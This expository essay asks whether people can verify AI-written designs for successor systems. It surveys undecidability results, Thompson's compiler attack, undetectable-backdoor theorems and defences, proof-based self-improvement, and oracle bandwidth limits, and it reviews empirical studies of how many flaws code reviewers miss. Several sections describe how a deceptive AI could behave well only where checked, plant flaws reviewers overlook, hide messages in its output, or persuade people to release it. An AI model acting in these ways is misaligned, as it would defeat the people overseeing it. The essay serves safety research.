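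John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks reviewers will have trouble judging an AI's plans long before those plans are superhuman. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comic video in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client takes the explanation to mean that it is possible in principle. Wentworth argues that people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be in the client's position. They may misunderstand the answer, or pick a bad adviser, since it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. They may also fail to notice a mistake, and then they can't correct it by trial and error.

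In his main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them and that they can trust its answer. The inspection is accurate, but nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

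A reviewer replies under Wentworth's essay that people can understand ideas they could not have invented, so even an imperfect client can get some value from an expert. The reviewer adds that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment could not convince the people who needed the solution. Leike had made a similar argument. Wentworth recommends that the client learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. This seems right for the penalty. An engineer who has trained models under several reward functions would probably ask what happens to the questions the model no longer asks, while a newcomer might only confirm that the code subtracts 0.1.

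### Judging the designer as well as the design

Besides judging the design, the reviewer can judge the process that produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction between output and process in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). To judge a textbook on string theory, someone can check the equations or find out who wrote it and how. For the penalty, the engineer could ask how developers trained the AI that proposed it, how the AI's earlier proposals turned out, and whether its internal workings show why it made this one.

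People routinely rely on such evidence with human colleagues, usually without noticing. They often have good reason to think that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and Carlsmith notes that this may be harder to establish for an AI. His earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describe much of the alignment problem as coping with changes in how far people can rely on checking outputs. As outputs become harder to judge, people have to rely more on evidence about the process that produced them. An AI that was deliberately misleading its developers could corrupt that evidence too, for example by behaving well wherever they could check.

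If an engineer accepts a tool AI's design because she trusts the system that wrote it, she depends on that system's goals and competence, much as she would with an agent. She then loses much of what made the tool attractive.

How often she has to do this depends on the subject. Carlsmith is most hopeful where a clear number measures success, and fairly hopeful where experiments or mathematics can test an idea, as in ordinary science. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue. Clear numbers measure the multiplication routine's success, and experiments can reveal a good deal about the penalty. An overall safety argument is at least partly conceptual if it must hold once the successor is much more capable than anything its developers have tested. Carlsmith would have AI automate experimental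 research first and use some of the results to get better at checking conceptual work. He is optimistic about AI at about the level of top human experts, and leaves open the harder problem of checking far more capable systems.

### Asking only for designs that people can follow

Engineers could also refuse designs they cannot read. A proposal called constructability would replace large neural networks, as far as possible, with ordinary code written by AI. People and other AI systems would read and test each change before adding it to the program, as software teams already do, and they would try the program in simulation before using it. The neural network that writes the code would stay confined. If this worked, the engineer could read the successor's explicit rule for when to ask a question, instead of guessing what a penalty would train it to do.

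The proposal's supporters cite Stockfish, a chess program that was superhuman before it began using deep learning in 2020. In the years before that change, its rating rose by more than 700 points while its code stayed about the same length. The supporters do not know whether plain code could match the best Go programs, or even GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their small trial suggests a considerable loss of performance. They divided a flower into parts such as petals and centre, trained tiny networks to recognise them, and combined the results. On a balanced set of pictures, where guessing would get half right, this method reached 76% accuracy, against 92% for a small network trained in the usual way. Because the method still relied on neural networks, the trial did not test fully readable code.

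One critic pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. The critic argued that a planted flaw can look like an honest mistake, so reviewers would have to find every bug to be sure of finding it. The critic suggested strict coding rules, such as requiring every loop to have a limit that a checking program can confirm. Another reader wanted a trial that used text and tested for some property resembling safety, because recognising flowers has little to do with safety. The supporters assume for now that the network writing the code is not engaged in deep deception. They also need AI companies to agree not to use such networks directly, an arrangement they consider unstable.

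In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) would keep neural networks but change how people take part in the research. They want developers to train AI specifically to work with human researchers at every stage, from choosing a problem to analysing errors. They call this co-improvement, in contrast to self-improvement that leaves people out. It would give the engineer some of the evidence about process that Carlsmith values. If she had helped choose the problem and plan the experiments, she would know why the penalty was in the design and which alternatives had failed, though she still could not read the trained weights. The paper lists safety, correctness and the interpretability of modifications as open problems for systems that change their own algorithms or architecture.

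Gwern's argument about delay suggests that co-improvement would be slower than a loop without people, at least once the AI could do the research alone. Weston and Foerster expect the opposite for now, because people and AI have different strengths and current AI cannot yet fully improve itself. Their position paper includes no experiment comparing the two approaches. They quote advocates of AI that learns from its own experience, who concede that such systems give people fewer opportunities to intervene and so require more trust. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to surpass people in more and more respects, and the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. By then, the human partner would know how the research had been done but might understand the result no better than Wentworth's client.

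## What mathematics says about inspecting programs and models

The reviewer could check Strassen's formulas with four short sums, but no program can check every design for her. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that nobody can write a program that reads any successor's code and always reports correctly whether the successor could ever do some forbidden thing. Later researchers proved related results about trained models, some more discouraging than Rice's and some less.

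### Why no program can check every program

Rice's theorem builds on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were such a program, called `halts`. Then we could write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses `halts` to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. The second program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would stop exactly if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so `halts` cannot exist.

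Now suppose a company sells a checker that always answers correctly whether a program will ever delete the customer database. An engineer who wants to know whether some program P stops on an input x could use the checker like this:

1. She writes a new program, Q, with two instructions. The first runs P on x inside a simulation, where P cannot touch the real database. The second deletes the database.
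2. She gives Q to the checker without running it.
3. If P stops on x, Q reaches its second instruction and deletes the database. If P runs forever, Q never gets that far. The checker's answer about Q therefore tells her whether P stops.

The checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the company's claim must be false. With small changes, the same argument works for any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks.

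Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, so the engineer still has options. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a verdict. For example, it could approve programs with no instruction capable of reaching the database and return "don't know" for the rest. It would turn away some harmless programs, but the engineer needs only one successor she can approve. The critic of constructability who wanted every loop to have a confirmed limit was using the same idea, since a program with such limits always stops and nobody has to solve the halting problem for it. The engineer can also require a proof along with the program, as Strassen's formulas effectively provide. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will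 always meet a given standard, but that developers could still build systems with guarantees from the ground up.

Rice's theorem does not apply to many neural networks. A network of fixed size that processes its input once always finishes, and if it has a finite number of possible inputs, someone could in principle try them all. The obstacle is the time this would take. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once you know which units are passing numbers on, the rest is simple arithmetic. But 300 such units have up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

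*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on this difficulty, including a 2017 finding by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every such network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result concerns the worst case, and a verifier may handle a particular small network quickly. The verifier still needs a mathematical statement of the property to check, such as "changing one pixel slightly never changes the label." Nobody knows how to write "the model asks a question when the request is unclear" in that form.

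### Clean source code and a compromised compiler

A compiler is a program that translates the source code a reviewer reads into the machine code a computer runs. Hardly anyone reads the machine code. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so an existing copy of the compiler has to translate each new version.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that recognises the program that checks passwords at login and adds a second password, known only to the attacker, to the compiled program. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the change. Thompson therefore added a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the compiled version. The attacker can then delete both changes from the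 compiler's source, and a reviewer who read every line of both programs' source code would find nothing wrong. When the altered compiler compiles the clean source, it produces another altered compiler, and this continues for as long as people build each compiler with the last.

A tool AI that has only displayed text has had no chance to alter the engineer's compiler, but a coding agent that has worked for a year on a company's software, including the tools that build its models, has had many. A model that writes training data for its successor also passes on something that doesn't appear in the training program's source code. A 2026 experiment on self-improvement borrows Thompson's title.

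David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, worked out a remedy in the 2000s called diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect compiler, its source code, and a second compiler from somewhere else:

```
stage1 = second_compiler(source of the suspect compiler)
stage2 = stage1(source of the suspect compiler)
compare stage2 with the suspect compiler, bit by bit
```

The machine code of `stage1` will differ from the suspect compiler's, because the second compiler chooses its instructions differently. But `stage1` should still behave as the source code specifies, so when it compiles that source, its output should be exactly what an untampered copy of the suspect compiler would have produced. That output will match the suspect compiler's file if the suspect compiler was really built this way from its published source, and will differ if the suspect compiler carries Thompson's trick.

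Wheeler tried the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and proved that it works under certain assumptions. The second compiler may have bugs, but it must not contain a trick aimed at this particular source code. The translation has to give the same output every time, and the computer making the comparison must be trustworthy. A match establishes only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source.

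Repeating a model's training on independent equipment and comparing the weights would be a useful check of the same kind, but it rarely works for large training runs. These runs spread the arithmetic over thousands of chips, so the order of the additions varies. This changes the rounding errors, and the small differences grow as training continues. Two runs will usually produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with either, so a mismatch would not prove tampering.

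### Backdoors that nobody can find in the weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, and could sell a service that uses it to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

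Random testing will not help the bank. If the altered applications make up one in a trillion of all possible applications, ten million random tests have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. The cryptographers prove two theorems about whether a cleverer investigation could do better.

One theorem covers every kind of classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but assumes that the investigator can only run the model and look at its answers. It also assumes that one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate these functions quickly but cannot feasibly reverse them, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under these assumptions, the firm can give any classifier a backdoor such that no efficient investigator without the key can find an input on which the original and altered versions disagree. Someone who examined the weights might still notice the addition.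 More training would not necessarily remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it.

The other theorem is more worrying for a reviewer because no efficient method can tell whether the model has a backdoor, even when the investigator has full access to the weights, the network's design and the training data. The firm uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure, but tampers with the random numbers only. Leike's list of things that are hard to check includes this trick.

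The theorem covers only two narrow classes of model: ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, and models that use a technique called random Fourier features. In both, the first layer of weights is random and training adjusts what comes after it. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern planted in random data. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that networks normally go through.

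Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the random Fourier features version of the 2022 backdoor can find misleading inputs at least as good as those the key provides. That version therefore gives its owner no special power, even though nobody can detect it.

Their own result removes this weakness and covers deep networks, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random grid of numbers that compresses the input. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that similar inputs to them give similar outputs and different inputs give different outputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within some range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph. The trainer can then change any input drastically while barely changing the network's output. For example, the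 network could give almost the same output for a scrambled picture of a boot as for the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently produce such a pair of inputs, even though everyone can see all the weights.

The detection half of this result holds however much computing power the investigator has. It depends on ε, which measures how far dishonestly trained models differ statistically from honestly trained ones. If ε is 0.01 and the two kinds are equally likely, the best possible investigator guesses correctly 50.5% of the time. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ε is about the square root of m/n, where the first layer turns n numbers into m. A layer that turned a million numbers into 100 would give an ε of about 0.01, while one that halved the number of inputs would give about 0.7, which guarantees very little.

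The first layer of a language model is normally trained too, so language models do not meet the first condition. In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box backdoors, which survive inspection of the weights, to some language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. No one has yet proved or disproved that an AI company's ordinary training could conceal an undetectable backdoor in a large language model.

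If the tool gives the engineer code and a training recipe rather than finished weights, she can generate the random starting weights herself, which blocks a backdoor planted through them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such remedies, including cryptographic proofs that a training run followed its instructions. They add that these remedies protect a customer who is buying only computing power, and that protection is much harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, as the tool does for the engineer.

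### Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

A reviewer doesn't necessarily need to know whether a model has a backdoor. It might be enough to raise an alarm when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that Christiano founded. They define it as a game:

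1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the kind of input it will receive.
2. Chance picks one such input as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the honest model on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input, or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

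With unlimited computing time, the defender does well if the backdoor is rare enough. She runs the model on other inputs, uses the results to predict its output on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual output. A rare backdoor is unlikely to affect the examples she learns from, so the prediction shows what the model would have done without the backdoor. How rare the backdoor must be depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in 1,000.

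This can take an enormous amount of time, but there is a shortcut for some models. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, with each answer leading to another question or a verdict. Each question splits random inputs in half, so only about one in a billion reaches a given verdict 30 questions down. If the tree has 1,000 verdicts, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending up that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit deep in the tree, so an input that triggers it passes through many questions. A random trigger is unlikely to go that deep in the tree without the backdoor. The defender can therefore count the questions and raise an alarm if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the model reached its answer.

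Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for models in general. Here, "models in general" means polynomial-size circuits, a class that covers roughly everything a computer can work out in a reasonable number of steps. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model scrambled in that way, though it could produce one that is hard to understand in a looser sense.

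The researchers study backdoors because they worry that an AI might learn to cooperate in training and stop cooperating when it recognises that training is over. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed, because the trigger in the game is random, while a deceptive model's trigger would be any sign that nobody is checking. However, developers would have the whole history of the model's training, which the defender in the game lacks.

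Another approach is to disable the backdoor without looking for it, as people wash their hands without checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n, so the count restarts at zero when it reaches n. Suppose n is 100, the program is wrong on about 15% of sums, and a user wants 47 + 38. She picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 47 + 20 and 38 − 20, then for the sum of the two results, 67 + 18. She gets 85 without ever giving the program the original sum. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of error, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. If she repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be correct, even if somebody had sabotaged 47 + 38 in particular.

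The trick works because the structure of sums lets her replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend it to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function or a polynomial, and to some simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable way to replace "should the assistant delete this database without asking?" with random questions.

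In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies backdoors planted through training data. The attacker picks some training examples, labels them according to a secret rule, and relies on training to teach the model that rule. If training can teach the model the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by repeating the procedure. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's success in reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

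This result is more encouraging than the theorems about weights, but the defender must already have examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, as she might after an incident. Kaneko makes no claim about detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, edit the weights directly, or design the training inputs themselves around the secret rule.

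### Changing only after a proof

If checking arbitrary designs is so hard, an AI could make only changes it can prove are improvements. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, called a Gödel machine. It starts with a program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function, which measures how well it is doing. When the search finds a proof that switching to some new code now would give higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine switches. It may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

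A reviewer would then have to check the axioms instead of the design. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the test score from the earlier example, it could correctly prove that design C, which treats silence as permission, beats B. It would also need axioms about its surroundings, and nobody has axioms that would let it deduce what a language model will learn from being penalized for asking questions.

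The search is also far too slow. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, groups Gödel machines with methods that consider all possible source code up to some length and select what they can prove to be better. He judges such searches infeasible in practice. He also describes a system with enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement, which is much closer to what AI companies now do. Testing makes progress possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the replacement is better, as a proof would.

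Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, then researchers at MIRI, studied a difficulty that would remain even with unlimited computing time. Suppose an AI acts only when a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, proves that the action is safe. Suppose also that it is to build a more capable successor that acts under the same condition. The AI can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because if it could predict them all, the successor would hardly be more capable. It needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

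T cannot provide that guarantee. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic can do this. So an AI that requires proof cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

An AI can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation must then reason in a weaker system than the one before. If the first AI starts ten steps above the weakest useful system, it can begin a chain of ten successors, and the last cannot approve another useful one. Fallenstein and Soares discussed several ways around this obstacle but regarded the problem as unsolved.

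A person can still have good reason to trust a successor. Mathematicians use axioms whose consistency they cannot prove from those axioms, and they have good reasons to, such as a century of work without a contradiction. The obstacle applies to an AI that accepts only proof. An AI or engineer that accepts strong evidence avoids it, but their confidence in the successor is then only as good as the evidence.

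### Limiting the answer

People can ask for a short answer instead of checking a long one. Information theorists measure an answer's size in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two possibilities, two bits between four, and three bits between eight.

| Form of the answer | Bits |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 |
| One of eight designs | 3 |
| One of 1,024 options | 10 |
| A program of 1,000 lines, with 40 eight-bit characters a line | up to 320,000 |
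| 27 billion weights of 16 bits each | up to 432 billion |

Real programs carry less information than the maximum because grammar and habit make much of the text predictable, but they still have plenty of room for a hidden message. If each of the 1,000 lines has two equally good versions, the AI's choices could carry a 1,000-bit message, and a reviewer who confirmed that each line was correct would not see it.

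*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would persuade or trick people into releasing it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. To choose a successor this way, the engineer's colleagues would write eight designs and the oracle would pick one. The engineer would build that design and another chosen at random from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The paper suggests this kind of comparison for choosing research projects.

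Three bits cannot carry a new design, so the oracle cannot add anything that people did not write. A hostile oracle could still use them to pick the worst of the eight designs, including one with a serious flaw that its designers missed. The company also gives up most of what it wanted from the AI, since its own people have to invent the designs.

Asking more questions restores some of the usefulness and some of the risk. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 options, which takes 10. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it safe to ask two oracles for 5 bits each if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If people can only judge the two halves together, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over two answers unless it cares only about the reward for its next answer.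 Half a design is usually impossible to test, so designs do not divide well into 5-bit pieces.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also suggests checking a large set of answers by thoroughly examining a random sample, chosen after the oracle has given them all. If 1,000 sampled answers are all correct, people can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the total are wrong. Among 100,000 answers, that still allows for nearly 300 wrong ones. This standard is reasonable for ordinary errors, but a saboteur may need only one wrong answer to succeed.

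Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, doesn't limit the length of answers but removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers. Most of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. Occasionally, say once in a hundred times, a random event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the actual outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden, and it can't predict when that will happen, so its best strategy is always to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

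An experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions, but it remained wrong about profits when people did see them.

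For some questions about a successor, that is the right kind of error. Suppose the engineer asks what the successor's worst failure will be in its first year. If she reads the answer and fixes the problem, the prediction becomes false, so an oracle rewarded for being right after she reads it would score higher by naming a failure she can't prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can act on and thereby make false. A counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for avoiding such predictions. But it can be scored only when its answer stays hidden, so people must be willing to let the successor run without the warning in those cases.

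The scheme works much less well if she asks for the design itself. To reward a design, the automatic system has to find out how good it is by building and running the successor. It would have to do this in exactly the cases where nobody had read the design.

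## Experiments on how many flaws human code reviewers find

A theorem can show that no method will catch every flaw, but the engineer also needs to know how many flaws people catch in practice. Software researchers have measured this since the 1970s. In one of the best results, a team found 82% of the known errors in a program by reading its design and code, while in one of the worst, only one of 33 reviewers noticed a security flaw. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they asked the reviewers to look for.

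### Inspections at IBM

The 82% comes from Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, a 1976 paper that set out IBM's procedure for formal inspections. Four people usually take part: the designer, the programmer who turns the design into code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each studies the material alone before they meet. At the meeting, one of them, usually the programmer, explains the design in his own words, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. When somebody sees an error, the moderator notes it and the team moves on without discussing how to fix it. If fixing the errors means reworking more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

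Teams used the method on designs written in English prose as well as on code, so the engineer could try it on most of her forty pages.

In one systems-programming project, inspections found about two thirds of all errors reported during development. The share was higher at the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a business program of 4,439 lines. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines, and early testing found another 8. The final acceptance test and six months of use revealed no more, so inspections had caught 38 of every 46 known errors.

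Fagan defines an inspection's efficiency as the errors it finds divided by all the errors present beforehand. Nobody knows that total, so in practice he divides by the number of errors eventually found. If Aetna's program had contained another 10 errors per thousand lines that nobody ever noticed, the true efficiency would have been 68%. This may not matter much for a business program, because an error that six months of use doesn't expose is probably not doing much harm. A backdoor in a successor could also stay inactive for six months. It would be missing from both counts, so the measured efficiency would still be 82%.

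An inspection also depends on knowing what the program is supposed to do. Fagan defines an error as anything that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected or specified result. In the earlier example, one line of design C makes the successor treat silence as permission. If nobody has thought about what the successor should do when no one answers, a team could follow every branch, see what that line does, and have no reason to record it as an error.

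This kind of reading is slow. For systems programs, Fagan allows an hour of individual preparation for every 125 lines of code and an hour of meeting for every 150. He limits meetings to two hours each, because teams find fewer errors after that, and to two a day. If the engineer's design includes 2,000 lines of code, each of the four inspectors would need 16 hours to prepare, and the team would need seven meetings over four days. That comes to nearly 120 hours of work, not counting the time to fix errors.

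### Reading speed and the size of a change

Most companies now use code review instead, and reviewers type their comments on screen beside the code. The best-known advice on how fast to read comes from Smart Bear, which sells software for these reviews. Smart Bear studied its own tool at Cisco and described the results in an article on CMCrossroads. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's conferencing software before it went into the shared code. By May 2006, Smart Bear had data from 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code.

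The resulting advice is to review fewer than 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, to read fewer than 300 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. These numbers are more precise than the evidence supports. Conley writes in his blog post on the study that the defect records in the tool's database were unreliable, so the researchers picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. They counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a renamed variable counted the same as a security hole.

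Nobody told the developers how fast to read, either. Reviewers took very different amounts of time over the same code, and the study found no clear explanation. If slow readers found more flaws, their speed might be the reason, or conscientious people might both read slowly and ask for more changes. Smart Bear also had a commercial interest in showing that light review with its tool was effective.

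The average review at Cisco covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large changes may have raised the average, but reviewing a change of that size at 300 lines an hour takes more than four hours. Fagan's limits are tighter, allowing about 600 lines a day over two meetings. The two sources give different speeds, but by either standard a careful reader can review only hundreds of lines a day.

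Smart Bear also reported that reviewers found fewer defects in changes the author had annotated in advance. The usual explanation is that writing the notes makes authors check their own work. But the notes may also lead reviewers to see the code as its author does, and so to miss defects. An AI's design may come with several pages of fluent explanation, and the engineer can't determine from the Cisco figures which effect to expect.

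### What reviewers comment on

A reviewer can find many flaws in a design without finding any dangerous ones. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the findings from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. One of the researchers attended and recorded the company's meetings. The company's reviewers found 388 defects and the students found 371.

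About three quarters of these had no effect on what the program visibly did. They were flaws such as an unclear name, a missing comment or a function in the wrong place, which make a program harder to understand or change later. Only about 20% of the company's findings, and 13% of the students', were faults that might make the program fail, and the rest were false alarms. Siy and Votta had found a similar share of such faults, 18%, in an earlier study of 130 inspection sessions.

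The programmers had already tested their code in some way, so many of the obvious failures were probably gone before anyone read it. Mäntylä and Lassenius also did not measure how many faults the reviewers missed. But their results suggest that the number of comments on a design is poor evidence of its safety. If the engineer's colleagues return the design with 50 remarks, divided in the same proportions as at the company, about 10 will concern what the successor does. The other remarks still have some value, since a clearer design is easier to check when the next version arrives.

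Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers then sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions and found that only 78, or 14%, were about defects. Most of those concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security. Another 165 comments suggested tidier or more readable code. One senior developer said he had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

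Bacchelli and Bird think the main obstacle for reviewers is understanding the change. The developers they interviewed said the hardest part of a review was working out what a change was for. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said people who knew a file gave different feedback on it, mostly deeper and more detailed. Reviewers often gave up on the written description and talked to the change's author.

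The paper also warns that if the author of a change is the only expert on it, nobody else is qualified to review it. This applies directly to designs written by an AI. The engineer can ask the AI to explain its reasoning, as a Microsoft developer would ask a colleague, and that should help her find honest mistakes. But if she suspects that the AI has planted a flaw, she has less reason to trust its explanation, because the same AI wrote both.

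### Looking for security flaws

To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers need code with flaws they already know about, because counting comments cannot show it. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired developers to review a web application with known vulnerabilities, some of which the researchers had added. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues describe those developers' success as relatively low and report their own larger experiment.

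The study's 146 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Nobody told them that the study was about security. Eighty reviewed code with an SQL injection flaw, one of the most familiar flaws in web software. The program pasted whatever the user typed as an employee number straight into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command and change what the database did. The other 66 reviewed code with a less familiar flaw. Employees could buy extra days of holiday, but the program never checked that the number of days was positive, so somebody who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

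After the first review, the researchers told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and asked anyone who had missed it to look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Missed both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative number of days (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

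Both flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, which is to check what the user types. But many developers recognise an SQL injection because they have seen one in a textbook. To notice the negative number, a reviewer has to imagine an employee doing something odd and work out what the program would do next. The line that treats silence as permission is closer to the negative number. It is short and easy to read, but no textbook shows it, and it looks harmless unless the reviewer considers what happens on a night when nobody answers.

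Some participants missed the negative number because they stopped at an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted. Several of them said they had mistaken that bug for the vulnerability.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether better instructions would help reviewers find flaws. They gave 150 participants code with two flaws. The code wrote sensitive information into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions. The others were told that the researchers were interested in security, and some also received a checklist, with either 22 questions or only the seven relevant to this code.

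| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 relevant questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A single instruction multiplied the odds of finding a flaw by eight, which is the paper's headline figure. The share of reviewers who found the leak rose about fifteenfold, and the share who found MD5 roughly tripled. Adding a checklist produced no further improvement that the researchers could distinguish from chance, even though they wrote the short checklist knowing which flaws it had to help reviewers find.

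The participants' explanations suggest why. Some had been thinking about readability, not security. One assumed that somebody else would assess security separately, and in a company where several people sign off on a design, each of them could assume the same. Others looked at the right line but misjudged it. One participant with a checklist considered the choice of MD5 and thought it was good. A checklist can direct the engineer to the reward function, but she still has to know enough to recognize a flaw in it.

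Security knowledge seems to help reviewers find flaws. While preparing the experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the code, without mentioning the flaws, to two security engineers, who found both. Two people are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that a company's reviewers could do better than the average volunteer. The engineer might copy the simplest part of the experiment by asking reviewers to look for anything that lets the successor act without permission, though this only works for dangers somebody has already thought of.

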